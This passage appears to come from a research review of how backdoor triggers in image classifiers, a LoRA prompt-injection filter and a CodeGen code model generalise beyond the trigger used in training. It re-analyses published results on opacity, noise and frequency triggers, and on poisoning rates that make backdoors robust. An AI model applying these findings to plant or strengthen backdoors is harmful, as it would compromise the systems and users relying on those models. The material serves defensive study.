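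Lin and colleagues also projected the activations for whole images onto two dimensions. Images with full-opacity patches formed a tighter group than those with half-opacity patches, which fell closer to clean images. The paper gives the patch opacity used to train this model as 0.5 in one place and 1.0 in another, so it is unclear whether the plot illustrates generalisation or overfitting.

"Overfitting" is perhaps the wrong word for this result. A model trained only on solid patches has no faint patches in its training data, under either label. The boundary could therefore fall anywhere between a clean image and a solid patch, and ordinary training puts it somewhere in the middle. The model has not memorised a particular opacity, since the model trained at 0.3 would then have failed at 1.0. Koffas and colleagues use the word differently, for a network's ability to learn from a few unusual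 examples, which their backdoors required.

The asymmetry also appears with triggers that have no location, such as JPEG compression of the whole image, where lower quality means stronger distortion. On CIFAR-10, a model trained on images at quality 80 still had an ASR of 85% at quality 10. A model trained at quality 10 had an ASR of 93% at quality 10, 41% at quality 50 and 11% at quality 90. Lin and colleagues found similar patterns in object detection and in text classifiers, where they varied how far a trigger word's representation moved towards that of a chosen hidden word. They also tested stickers and tinted plastic sheets in front of a camera. These physical attacks were less successful overall than the digital ones, but they worked when the trigger was larger or more opaque than the digital one used in training, and failed when it was weaker.

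Changing a trigger's size has less regular effects than changing its opacity. A more opaque patch changes the same pixels more strongly, but a larger one can put its features in new places. On 128-pixel images of faces, a model trained with a white ring eight pixels wide responded 95% of the time to a ring of ten pixels and 33% to one of twelve, which is close to the score for no trigger. A model trained with an eight-pixel flower shape, whose petals fan out, responded more than 99% of the time to flowers of up to 14 pixels. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap, since the larger ring runs through different pixels from the smaller one, while the larger flower still covers much of the same area. A model that had learned to respond to any white ring would have responded to the twelve-pixel ring too.

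Warping is another exception. On the faces, a model trained with the mildest distortion scored 96% at that strength but only 44% at two and a half times the strength, then partly recovered at higher strengths. A stronger warp bends the image differently rather than just adding more of the same change, so it does not always push the image further past the boundary.

Training on patches of two opacities largely removed the backdoor's weakness on faint patches. Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and, in some runs, gave half of the poisoned images a patch at opacity 0.1. They scored each model by its lowest and average attack success rate (ASR) across the test opacities.

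| Opacities in training | Worst ASR | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Best single opacity | 10.61% | 84.67% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 89.29% | 98.76% |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 92.77% | 99.08% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 66.98% | 92.83% |

The abstract of Lin and colleagues attributes the rise from 10.61% to 92.77% to mixing opacities 1.0 and 0.1, but the detailed results give 92.77% for mixing 0.7 and 0.1, and only 66.98% for mixing 1.0 and 0.1. The improvement is large either way. The backdoor was ineffective at its weakest setting, which the average of 84.67% for a single opacity does not show.

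The single-opacity results help explain why this works. A patch at opacity 0.1 is too faint to create a backdoor by itself. In the mixture, the network learns to detect the patch from the stronger copies, and learns from the faint ones to respond even when the patch is weak. Every test trigger is then at least as strong as the faintest training copy, and stronger triggers are easier to detect. The model has therefore not learned to handle triggers weaker than any it has seen.

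Differences of a few points between these figures deserve little weight. A model trained at opacity 1.0 and tested at 0.7 scores 97.0% in the main results and 91.6% in the tests against defences. Training on a faint trigger also gives inconsistent results, since opacity 0.3 produced a nearly perfect backdoor in the main experiment but an ASR of just 12% in a later one.

### One citation and 42 prefixes

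Some changes to a text trigger have no obvious ranking by strength. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a preprint of May 2026, the trigger used in training was a citation of section 3.2 of one RFC. The prompt-injection filter could learn from several features of this citation: the letters RFC, the document number, the word "section" and the overall form of a technical reference. The 42 test prefixes separate these features, much as Li and colleagues had separated a patch's location from its appearance.

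For the model with 50 poisoned examples, these were the mean attack success rates:

| Prefix | With a section number | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| RFC | 96% | 90% |
| Another technical authority | 17% | 18% |
| No authority | 5% | 3% (random rare phrases) |

Across the rows, adding a section number raises the score by six points for RFCs and does not change it for other authorities. Down the columns, replacing an RFC with another authority lowers the score by more than 70 points. Legal citations with numbered articles or rules scored 5%, and plain claims of authority scored 1%. The researchers therefore rejected the broad rule they had expected. The model responded to the letters RFC followed by a number, whichever RFC it was.

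The preprint describes the learned feature as the literal token RFC (a token is one of the fragments into which a language model divides text). This description is slightly too narrow, because the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 100% when the whole citation was in lowercase, although "rfc" and "RFC" are usually different tokens. Removing the space between the letters and the number made no difference either. The number may matter less than the description implies, because the tests did not include RFC without a number.

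Although the rule was rejected, other technical authorities scored well above random phrases, so the response seems to weaken as prefixes become less similar to the trained citation, instead of stopping at the letters RFC. However, each category contains only a few prefixes, so one unusually effective prefix could raise a category's average.

The researchers propose that the model first memorises the citation and later reorganises around the letters RFC. As evidence, they cite the ratio of ASR on new citations to ASR on the trained one, which was 64% with 15 poisoned examples, 49% with 20, 92% with 25 and 96% with 50. A simpler explanation that would give much the same figures is that new citations always provide a little less evidence for the backdoor than the trained one does, and the model changes its answer once the evidence passes a threshold. While the backdoor is weak, that small difference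 decides the answer on many prompts. Once it is strong, both kinds of citation pass the threshold on nearly every prompt, so the ratio approaches 100% even if what the model detects hasn't changed. The same effect occurred in images, where patches at 0.8 and 1.0 opacity had almost the same ASR despite different activations. Telling the two explanations apart would require the model's probabilities for each answer, since ASR measures only whether the answer changed.

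What the model learns also depends on the trigger. The researchers repeated the attack with a phrase about an administrator's authorisation, twice as long as the citation and made mostly of common English words. With 25 poisoned examples, its ASR averaged 79% over three runs, compared with 100% for the RFC citation. Changing the phrase's verb or ending did not disable the backdoor, but changing its case did, the reverse of the results for the RFC trigger. The backdoor also did not carry over to any other category of prefix. A rare abbreviation gives a model a single reliable cue, whereas a phrase of common words makes it rely on several words together. But a model may still pick a different cue when the trigger contains a rare abbreviation, as Llama 3.2 did when it relied on the word "per" in the original citation.

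### Comments and changes to program structure

A July 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed reports a much broader response. The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen, a 350-million-parameter model that writes Python, to insert a malicious line into its output when a trigger was present. The triggers were either ordinary-looking comments or structural changes that did not affect what the program did, such as a renamed variable or a statement with no effect. All the models used LoRA adapters of the same size.

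The researchers also tested paraphrases of the comment triggers. Each model had trained on one terse comment in 5% of its data, and the test replaced that comment with an ordinary English sentence of the same meaning. The models produced the malicious line 89% to 95% of the time with the trained comments and 15% to 22% with the paraphrases, so changing the wording removed most of the effect. Something beyond exact wording must still have carried over, because the models produced the line for only about 2% of clean programs.

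The researchers then trained models on three comments at once and raised the share of poisoned data. The mean response to paraphrases went up at every step:

| Poisoned data | Response to paraphrases | Response to clean programs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 7.2 |
| 5% | 18.7% | 2.0% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 21.5% | 7.5% | 14.0 |
| 20% | 33.5% | 16.5% | 17.0 |

They interpret this as a gradual move from memorising a string to representing its meaning. The last two columns make that doubtful. The rates for clean programs appear to come from a related set of models whose training data included paraphrases, so subtracting them gives only an approximate correction, but it removes nearly all of the increase above 5%. The extra poisoning may simply have made the models more likely to insert the malicious line into any program.

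The structural triggers gave the more surprising result. The researchers trained each model on one kind of structural change and tested it on all five. A model trained on one type of inserted statement responded to it 63% of the time and to the four unfamiliar changes 47% to 55% of the time. A model trained on rewritten numbers, such as $(1+1)$ in place of 2, responded to its own trigger 45% of the time and to the others 45% to 49%. If these figures hold up, the models had learned a rule close to "respond to code that looks odd", which is far broader than the attacker's trigger and the opposite of the narrow pattern in the RFC experiment.

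The preprint doesn't report how these same models respond to clean code. It compares the cross-trigger results with a baseline of 0.5% to 2%, but those values match its comment-trigger models. A single model trained on all five structural changes, with 5% poisoned data, inserted the malicious line into 17.5% of clean programs. Models trained on only one structural change might have a similar or higher rate, in which case less of their cross-trigger response would be due to odd-looking code.

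One of the five models, trained on renamed functions, barely responded to the other four triggers, with attack success rates between 0% and 7%. The researchers suggest that a renamed function is distinctive enough for the model to tell it apart from other unusual changes. But in that test the model responded to renamed functions only 5% of the time, so it had almost no backdoor behaviour to generalise.

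## Experiments that train on many triggers and test new ones

A model trained on one trigger could learn any of many rules that fit it, and training on varied triggers eliminates some of them. If the triggers are image patches that all have different pixels, no single pixel pattern predicts the target class, so training favours whatever the patches have in common. A model trained this way will probably respond to some new triggers, but those may differ from the training triggers in only one respect.

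A literature search found no study that tests held-out shapes, noise draws, frequency patterns and corners under one protocol. Feng and colleagues describe a similar gap, and they classify the best-known attacks with varied triggers as ones whose training data already included that variety. The evidence on the four families therefore comes from separate studies with different networks, poisoning rates and controls, so a higher score for noise than for corners would not show that models generalise better to new noise draws than to new corners.

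*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) comes closest to this kind of experiment in its range of triggers. It covers ten types, from a single pixel and a checkerboard to patterns computed for each image, and includes attackers who plant several independent triggers or combine several in one image. A good cross-family experiment would be to poison a model with nine of these types and test it on the tenth. Abad and colleagues varied the trigger's size, position and colour on four kinds of network and three datasets, but shape was not one of their main variables.

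Shape has the least evidence of the four families. The search found no experiment that trains a model on several shapes, such as triangles, squares and hexagons, and tests it on another, such as a pentagon. The closest results are for the resized rings and flowers described earlier, but each of those models was trained on a single shape. For frequency patterns, *Rethinking CNN’s Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* argues that networks memorise how a trigger's changes are distributed over frequencies. The best many-trigger experiments use random patches, noise, and triggers made separately for each image.

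### Random patches in fixed places

Salem and colleagues built three attacks with varied patches. The simplest, the Random Backdoor described earlier, fills each patch with new uniformly random pixels and puts it in one of four fixed places. Its success rate was 100%. The test set included images already in the target class, but this didn't inflate the rate, since the attack also worked on every other image.

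The backdoored models' accuracy on images without a trigger matched an unpoisoned model's on handwritten digits (99%) and faces (70%), and was less than two points lower on CIFAR-10. The models therefore didn't reach the perfect success rate by assigning every image to the target class.

The result rules out the exact-pattern hypothesis for this attack, because a model that had only stored its training patches would not respond to a new one.

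In a second version, every class is a target. The researchers divided the image into separate regions and gave each class its own, within which the patch could move up and down. The patches for all the classes came from the same distribution, so only their position indicated which class the attacker wanted. The success rate was still about 100% for every class. The models had learned to ignore the details of the patch and use its position to choose among ten classes, or eight for faces. *SFIBA* (2025) relies on the same ability and gives each target class its own block of the image and its own colour channel. It argues that a shifted trigger activates few of the neurons behind the original backdoor, so the model can link the new position to another class.

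A third version swaps the roles of pattern and position. A generator network receives random numbers and the desired class, and produces a patch for that class. All classes share the same set of positions, so only the pattern indicates the class. This attack also succeeded almost every time. The two versions used the same classifier designs, and what the classifiers learned depended on which feature of the patch predicted the label. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the generator trained together with the classifier and could settle on patterns that were easy for the classifier to separate, while randomly drawn patterns can't adapt in that way.

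A generator may also produce much less variety than its description suggests. On the digit images, an earlier generator without the class input made patches that looked almost identical. Salem and colleagues had to add a layer that randomly switches off outputs to make the patches clearly different. The success rate was 100% with both generators, but the first one's "new" triggers were practically the same as the trained ones.

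Varied triggers seem to need a lot of poisoned data. In Salem and colleagues' class-specific attack on digits, success began to fall when the poisoned share of the data dropped below 30%. Training the generator on other images first let them lower that share to about 10%. Koffas and colleagues planted a fixed patch in CIFAR-10 models by poisoning 0.2% of the data, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to trigger variety.

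### What a new draw leaves unchanged

A newly drawn patch has an unseen pattern, but the model saw many patches from the same distribution and in the same position during training. The researchers could have tested an unseen distribution by using patches with only black and white pixels, or shuffled fragments of photographs. They could also have tested an unseen position by training with three corners and testing the fourth.

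New draws also resemble old ones in ways that a network can easily measure. A five-by-five patch contains 40 pairs of adjacent pixels. Let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the values in one pair, and define the local contrast $C$ as the average difference:

$$C = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{\text{adjacent } i,j} \lvert p_i - p_j \rvert$$

Two independent values from the uniform distribution differ by 1/3 on average, so the expected contrast is also 1/3. Although the patches look nothing alike, their contrast varies little, with a standard deviation of about 0.045, so roughly 95% of draws fall between 0.24 and 0.42.

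A convolutional network can compute this number with simple operations. One filter subtracts a pixel from its neighbour to give the difference $d$, and a second filter does the subtraction the other way round. The usual activation function replaces negative values with zero, and the sum of the two outputs is the size of the difference:

$$\max(0, d) + \max(0, -d) = \lvert d \rvert$$

Adding these values over the patch gives the contrast. Adjacent pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a block of independent random pixels stands out. Detecting the patch is even easier on handwritten digits, because the corners of those images are always black and a model only needs to detect something bright there.

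Closeness in pixel values is a less plausible explanation. Two random five-by-five patches are on average about 2.0 apart in Euclidean distance, while each is only about 1.4 from a flat grey patch. If the model responded to closeness in pixel values, flat grey would be a better trigger than a new random patch. But clean photographs contain many smooth grey areas with correct labels, so the model should learn during training not to respond to them. An easy check would be to test a grey patch alongside the random ones.

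Salem and colleagues moved the trigger slightly in an experiment meant to test defences. They added a four-pixel black border around each triggered CIFAR-10 image, then cropped it back to its original size at a random position. Only one of the 81 possible crops leaves the patch where it was, yet the Random Backdoor still succeeded 89.2% of the time. Li, Zhai and colleagues used a fixed square on the same network design and photographs, and their backdoor tolerated small shifts far less well. Training with several positions and patterns seems to have made the Random Backdoor more tolerant, but its network had also trained on clean images before the attack, and the results don't separate these causes.

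A tolerance of four pixels is much narrower than a rule that covers the whole image. With the class-specific attack, 8 or 16 possible places for the trigger worked as well as four, but allowing every place in the image significantly reduced performance on both clean and triggered inputs. Training and testing used the same places, so these results show how hard the rule was to learn, not whether the model would extend it to new places.

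In another defence test, the researchers shrank each triggered image to half its width and enlarged it again, which blurs fine detail. If the shrinking averages blocks of four pixels, it removes the differences within a block and halves the typical difference between neighbouring blocks. The Random Backdoor's success rate fell to 57.4%, far lower than with cropping, as one would expect if the model detects contrast. This is only suggestive, because the blurring also cut clean accuracy by 15 points and would weaken many other cues.

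### Noise strength as the trigger

The trigger can also be noise spread over the whole image. *NoiseAttack* (Miah, Icer and colleagues, 2024) added Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve around zero, and used the strength of the noise to select the target class. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, noise was meant to make the model classify an airplane as a bird at a standard deviation of 5 and as a cat at 10. The training data also included noisy images of other classes with their correct labels. Responding to noise alone would get those images wrong, so the model had to learn to respond to the combination of an airplane and a noise level.

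The pixel values in a new draw of noise are new, but its strength is almost exactly that of the old draws. Miah and colleagues copied the same noise into all three colour channels, which leaves 1,024 independent values in a CIFAR-10 image. The relative error in estimating a standard deviation from $n$ such values is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2048}} \approx 2.2\%$$

Noise drawn at level 10 will therefore have a measured level between about 9.6 and 10.4 in 95% of images. The model receives the noise only as part of a photograph, and the photograph's texture makes the level harder to estimate, but levels 5 and 10 are easy to tell apart in principle. So a model's success on new noise drawn at a level it was trained on is weak evidence that it generalises.

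Noise at a level not used in training is a better test. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with one target class for each noise level. The success rate is the average over the target classes.

| Noise levels in training | Noise levels at test | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 97.2% |
| 5, 10 | 5, 13 | 93.2% |
| 5, 10, 12 | 3, 8, 13 | 91.5% |
| 5, 10, 12, 15 | 4, 8, 11, 13 | 77.2% |

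Most of the test levels did not occur in training, and in the last two rows none did. Miah and colleagues chose these levels by testing a range and reporting the one that gave each target its highest success rate. The results therefore show that some unfamiliar levels work very well, but they don't give the success rate for an unfamiliar level chosen without looking at the scores.

Still, the chosen levels hint at what the models learned. Level 13 was the best choice for the target trained at level 10 when there were two targets, for the one trained at 12 when there were three, and for the one trained at 15 when there were four. This pattern makes sense if the model estimates noise strength and divides the scale into intervals, one for each target. Adding a target at the top of the scale would then move the boundaries and put level 13 in a different interval. A model that had stored each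 level separately would have no obvious reason to behave this way.

This account also predicts more confusion between close noise levels, which Miah and colleagues found. With 10% of the data poisoned and airplanes as the altered class, a VGG-16 network assigned images to the wrong one of its two targets 12.3% of the time for levels 5 and 7.5, 2.8% for levels 5 and 10, and 1.5% for levels 5 and 12.5. The NoiseAttack results therefore support the neighbourhood hypothesis along one dimension, much as the opacity experiments did. Testing whether the models learned anything specific to Gaussian noise would require other kinds of noise, matched for strength.

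The published results also don't include a clean model tested on the same noisy images. Noise might make some clean networks mistake airplanes for birds, since both often appear against the sky. Ordinary mistakes like this may contribute to the average, but they seem very unlikely to bring it above 90% on their own for two or three different targets at different noise levels.

### Triggers taken from another image

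The experiments on random patches and noise suggest that training on varied triggers makes a backdoor respond to triggers it wasn't trained on. Attacks that give each image its own trigger complicate that conclusion. Every test image has a new trigger, so the ordinary success rate already measures the response to new triggers of the same kind. The cross-trigger test is stricter because it puts one image's trigger on another image.

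Li, Li and colleagues made their triggers with two networks designed to hide messages in images. An encoder hides a short string of text in an image as a faint pattern, and a decoder recovers the string. The attacker uses the same string for every poisoned image, but the pattern depends on the image. The researchers trained ResNet-18 classifiers on 200 ImageNet classes and on 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity faces, with 10% of the images poisoned.

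Swapping triggers between images cut the success rate to 23.3% on ImageNet but only to 98.1% on the faces. The researchers tentatively attributed the difference to faces resembling one another. Even on ImageNet, the swapped triggers sometimes worked, since the unpoisoned model scored 0.0%.

The triggers on faces were slightly fainter on average than those on ImageNet, so greater average strength can't explain the result. The reported image quality (the peak signal-to-noise ratio) corresponds to a typical change of about 9.4 grey levels per pixel on the faces and 11.1 on ImageNet, out of 255.

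The similarity explanation has some support because the researchers aligned and cropped the faces, so a pattern made for the area around one person's eyes would land on another person's eyes. A pattern made for a photograph of a dog would have no matching features to land on in a photograph of a bridge. But similar faces can't explain all of the generalisation. The face classifier also responded to 99.9% of photographs from a general collection when each carried a trigger the encoder had made for it. Those photographs need not contain an aligned face, so the classifier had learned something about the encoder's patterns that was not specific to faces.

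Another possible explanation is that the face classifier learned a coarser cue. Aligned faces are fairly uniform and smooth, so any faint texture of the right kind might separate poisoned images from clean ones. ImageNet images contain fur, grass, fabric and text, so such a coarse cue would cause false alarms on clean images, and training would favour a more specific one. Placing triggers taken from everyday photographs on faces could distinguish the two explanations. These triggers should mostly fail if the success of swapped triggers depends on similar images, but should still work if the face classifier learned a coarse cue.

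Running the decoder on the swapped images would be a more direct test. The training triggers all encode the same string, and moving a pattern to another image may destroy the string. The decoder would show whether it survives on faces but not on ImageNet. Images that encode a different string would be a good control from outside the trigger family, since a model that responds to them has learned the texture of the encoder's output rather than the string.

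Li, Li and colleagues also obtained success rates of 100% and 99.9% on images made entirely of random pixels, after the encoder had added its trigger. The paper doesn't give the result for the same images without a trigger. If the backdoor responds to noisy texture, those images might activate it by themselves, and the near-perfect scores would be evidence that it relies on a simple cue.

In the attack by Nguyen and Tran, each trigger is designed to work only on the image it was made for. A generator makes a pattern for each image and places it over part of that image. During training, 10% of the images have their own trigger and the target label. Another 10% have a trigger made for a different image but keep their true label, which trains the classifier to ignore mismatched triggers. An extra term in the training objective penalises the generator for making similar patterns for different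 images.

| Dataset | Success with own trigger | Accuracy with another image's trigger | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 88.2% | 94.7% |
| Traffic signs | 99.8% | 96.8% | 99.3% |

The middle column gives the share of images that the model still classified correctly with a mismatched trigger, so a high number means that the wrong trigger had little effect. On CIFAR-10, mismatched triggers raised the error rate by only about 6.5 percentage points over clean images. Neither the test images nor their triggers appeared in training, yet the model usually distinguished triggers that matched their images from those that didn't.

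Nguyen and Tran then trained a CIFAR-10 model without the mismatched examples. Its attack success rate and clean accuracy stayed the same, but its accuracy on images carrying another image's trigger fell to around 10%. A model that assigned every image to the target class would score 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to that class. Nguyen and Tran confirm that a trigger made for one image now worked on any other. The mismatched examples, rather than the variety of triggers, had therefore made the earlier model respond only to a trigger made for the same image.

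The strength of this effect depends on the share of counterexamples in the training data. Raising that share from 2.5% to 50% increased accuracy on mismatched triggers from 80% to 93%. *LOTUS* (2024) studies a different attack, which divides the images of one class into groups and gives each group its own trigger. It also reports that plain data poisoning was not enough to confine a trigger to its own group.

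This seems to conflict with the ImageNet result, where swapped triggers mostly failed even though the training included no mismatched examples. The two studies generated and added their triggers differently, which may explain the conflict, though neither study tested this. Nguyen and Tran trained their generator together with the classifier, and without mismatched examples the easiest solution for the pair is a feature that all the patterns share and that works on any image. Li, Li and colleagues trained their encoder beforehand to hide messages, so the classifier had to learn from the encoder's patterns, which depended heavily on the image. The way the trigger is added may also matter, because a pattern that covers part of an image stays largely intact when moved to another image, while a faint pattern added to existing pixels combines with them.

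### Where a simple cue is enough

A model that responds to new triggers may have learned a family rule, such as "any patch drawn from this distribution", or it may have learned a simple cue that all the triggers share with many things outside the family. The table lists the simplest cue that could explain each result.

| Experiment | New at test | Cue that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Random patches, one target | Pixel values | High local contrast at one of four places |
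| Random patches, a region for each class | Pixel values | High local contrast and its position |
| Gaussian noise | Pixel values and some strengths | Amount of noise and the class of the image |
| Hidden-string triggers on their own images | Image and trigger | Texture left by the encoder |
| Image-specific triggers with counterexamples | Image and trigger | No cue in the trigger alone |

A model that had only learned to detect high contrast would produce the same scores in all the random-patch experiments as one that had learned the uniform distribution. It would also respond to checkerboards, printed text or a patch of gravel. Only triggers that have one property without the other can distinguish the two explanations. A checkerboard has high contrast but isn't random, while a uniform random patch loses most of its contrast when blurred until it looks smooth. Until someone tests patches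 like these on the same model, contrast detection is the better explanation because it assumes less.

A result for many random patches also can't be extended to many shapes. Uniform noise gives every patch nearly the same contrast, so a network can succeed without detecting anything subtler than that contrast. Polygons differ in area, edge length and number of corners, and the network could rely on any of these. If a model trained on solid polygons responds to a solid pentagon, brightness in a small area would explain it, so testing the model on a hollow pentagon of the same size would be more informative.

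The experiments by Nguyen and Tran come closest to requiring a more complex rule. The same pattern activates the backdoor on one image and not on another, so the classifier must respond to some relation between the pattern and the image rather than to the pattern alone. The rule could still be simple, because the generator might have learned to place its pattern so that the pattern and image together form a feature, and the classifier would only need to detect that feature.

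That cue is probably coarser than the contrast between adjacent pixels. Nguyen and Tran smoothed their triggered CIFAR-10 images, which removes such fine contrast, and the attack's success rate stayed above 99% even when clean accuracy fell to 35.2%. Smoothing alone might have pushed images towards the target class, but results from another version of the attack make this less likely. In that version the target is the class after the true one, so the attack can succeed reliably only if the network also recognises the image. With the strongest smoothing, this attack succeeded on 35.3% of images and clean accuracy was 34.8%, so the triggers evidently still worked on about as many images as the network could recognise.

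## Evidence from the frequency content of triggers

Nguyen and Tran's smoothing test roughly checked whether their backdoor relied on fine detail or on broad areas of light and dark. Analyzing spatial frequencies gives a more exact answer. Another rule a model might learn is to respond to any image with extra content at certain frequencies, whatever its pixels look like.

### Stripes with different pixels and the same frequency

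The frequency of a wave is the number of times it repeats across the image. The Fourier transform gives each wave in an image an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its peaks. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, used a single wave as a trigger for traffic-sign classifiers:

$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

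Here $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a pixel, $m$ is the number of columns, $f$ is the frequency and $\Delta$ is the strength in grey levels. This produces faint vertical stripes.

Take one row of eight pixels, with a strength of 20 and a frequency of 2, and number the columns from 0. Pattern $A$ is the wave itself, and pattern $B$ is the same wave moved one pixel to the left:

$$A = (0, 20, 0, -20, 0, 20, 0, -20) \qquad B = (20, 0, -20, 0, 20, 0, -20, 0)$$

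The two patterns differ at every pixel. To find how much of frequency $k$ a row $x$ contains, the Fourier transform compares the row with a cosine and a sine of that frequency and combines the results:

$$M_k = \sqrt{\Big(\sum_j x_j \cos\tfrac{2\pi k j}{m}\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_j x_j \sin\tfrac{2\pi k j}{m}\Big)^2}$$

At frequency 2, the cosine sum is 0 for $A$ and 80 for $B$, while the sine sum is 80 for $A$ and 0 for $B$, so both patterns have a magnitude of 80. At frequencies 0, 1, 3 and 4 both have a magnitude of 0. Their magnitude spectra are therefore identical, and the patterns differ only in phase.

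A convolutional network could treat patterns $A$ and $B$ alike. Suppose a filter subtracts from each pixel the one two places to its right, wrapping around at the edge. If the network then sets negative results to zero and averages over the row, it gets 10 for both patterns. A network with a separate weight for each position could just as easily learn $A$ and ignore $B$.

Triggers with the same spectrum can produce images with different spectra when added to a photograph. If the photograph already has a sine sum of 30 at frequency 2, the magnitude at that frequency becomes 110 with $A$, about 85 with $B$, and 50 with the stripes moved by two pixels.

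Many backdoor studies use a related method, the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which compares the image only with cosines in fixed positions, so its coefficients depend on where the stripes in the image lie. If a wave repeats every eight pixels, shifting it by two pixels can make the main coefficient 2.4 times as large. "The same frequency content" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

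### A trace that many triggers leave

Colours in photographs mostly change gradually, so low frequencies dominate, and the average strength of a frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) compared the average DCT spectra of clean images with those of images carrying eight kinds of trigger, including a white square, a watermark and a picture of Hello Kitty blended faintly over the whole image. All eight added strong high-frequency content.

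High-frequency content has different causes in different triggers. A small patch has sharp edges, which only high frequencies can produce. Blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Triggers made by a generator network contain traces of how the network enlarges its output.

Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on DCT spectra of clean images and of images they had altered in five generic ways: white blocks, coloured blocks, random noise, shadows and blends. None of the test triggers appeared in its training data. The detector identified 98.50% of triggered images on average across three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it identified 90.5% of images with the white square, while a detector trained on the pixels identified 1.4%.

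This average doesn't include false alarms. Half of each test set was clean, so the false alarm rate can be calculated from the detection rate and the overall accuracy. For the watermark trigger, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 12% on traffic signs. When Zeng and colleagues trained the detector on CIFAR-10 and used it on traffic signs, it caught 99.99% of the watermarked images but flagged 63% of the clean ones. Fine-tuning on 200 traffic-sign images cut the false alarm rate to about 17%.

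The triggers absent from training were also similar to those used in it. A random white block is much like the white square, and a random blend is much like the Hello Kitty blend.

Backdoor triggers often have high-frequency traces, but they can work without them. Zeng and colleagues also computed a smooth trigger with no high-frequency content, and a CIFAR-10 model trained with 10% poisoned data responded to it 97.25% of the time. They optimised this trigger to fool a clean model, so poisoning may account for only part of that rate. The average response rate for random patches and photographs passed through a smoothing filter was 75.54%.

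The detector did not generalise well to smooth triggers. After fine-tuning on one filtered trigger, it recognised that trigger with 95.67% accuracy but failed on other filtered triggers. When it was fine-tuned on the optimised smooth trigger instead, its detection rate on filtered triggers it had not seen in training averaged 89.37%.

### Why the detector's success says little about the backdoored model

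The detector was trained on five kinds of alteration under a single label, which favours learning whatever they have in common. When a model is backdoored with a white square, the square is the only trigger in its training data, and nothing in that data favours the cue that the square shares with a blended picture. A model could use a property shared by many triggers, but only testing the model would show whether it does.

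The patch experiments suggest that some models do not use a trigger's Fourier magnitudes. Moving a small square leaves these magnitudes unchanged, just as moving the stripes did, so a model that relied on them would still respond to the moved square. But the backdoor that Li and colleagues tested usually failed after a small shift.

Defenders can still use the frequency trace that triggers share without knowing which trigger the model learned. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a defence for models that several parties train together without pooling their data. The defence adds noise to the high frequencies of training images as a stand-in for unknown triggers. The choice of high frequencies follows a comparison of spectra in which a block of pixels changed one of the higher bands most.

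### The claim that networks memorise a frequency distribution

Rao, Wang and Liu make a stronger claim in *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain*. They argue that a convolutional network memorises how a trigger changes the distribution of an image's frequencies, and can therefore respond "even if the triggers are diverse or not fixed". The paper is peer-reviewed and listed as a poster at ICLR 2024.

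Rao and colleagues studied four attacks: a fixed patch, Nguyen and Tran's image-specific patches, a slight warping of the image, and the hidden-string triggers of Li, Li and colleagues. They split the DCT spectrum into a low part and a high part and trained networks on images rebuilt from only one part. With a cut-off at one third, the low part holds a ninth of the coefficients and the high part holds four ninths. The remaining four ninths are in neither part because they are low in one direction and high in the other.

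Networks trained on only the high frequencies of the images learned all four backdoors quickly, although they classified new clean images poorly. Networks trained on only the low frequencies learned the two visible triggers but had difficulty with the warping and the hidden strings, which change low frequencies very little. A related experiment kept the clean image whole and added only the low or high frequencies of the trigger's changes. The visible triggers worked with either, but the warping and the hidden strings needed middle and high frequencies.

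Rao and colleagues then used fixed random noise as the trigger and varied its strength. High-frequency noise needed an intensity of only 0.06 to reach a high ASR, while low-frequency noise had a lower ASR even at 0.8. They conclude that high frequencies are easier to exploit because they are only weakly tied to an image's true label.

The ratio of about 13 between those intensities overstates the difference. If this experiment used the same cut-off of one third, the high-frequency part has four times as many coefficients as the low-frequency part, so noise of equal intensity there changes the image twice as much. That reduces the ratio to about 7.

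What remains may also have a simpler explanation. Photographs vary much more at low frequencies than at high ones, so a low-frequency trigger has to stand out against more natural variation. In support of this, Barni and colleagues found that a gradual brightening from left to right worked as a trigger on handwritten digits, which have plain dark backgrounds, but that networks had trouble detecting it on textured traffic signs.

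These experiments tested each network on the same part of the spectrum it was trained on and kept the noise fixed, so none of them held out a frequency pattern. Rao and colleagues also kept only the highest quarter of a patch's frequencies, and ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.82%, compared with 99.99% for the full patch. Clean accuracy differs between the two versions, which indicates that they trained a separate network for each rather than testing one network on a changed copy of its trigger.

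Rao and colleagues come closest to testing varied triggers with their own attack, which makes each trigger from a different photograph of the target class. Its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100% with 10% of the data poisoned and at least 99.96% with 2%. But every trigger occupied the same quarter of the spectrum. The triggers may also have been very similar, because a few very low frequencies dominate most photographs and the team rescaled the pieces it took to a common range. The result resembles the one for random patches, where the pixels were new at test time and almost everything else stayed the same.

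Near the end of the paper, Rao and colleagues suggest training with an invisible trigger and attacking with a physical one with the same frequency distribution. This would directly test their claim, but they offer it only as a possible use.

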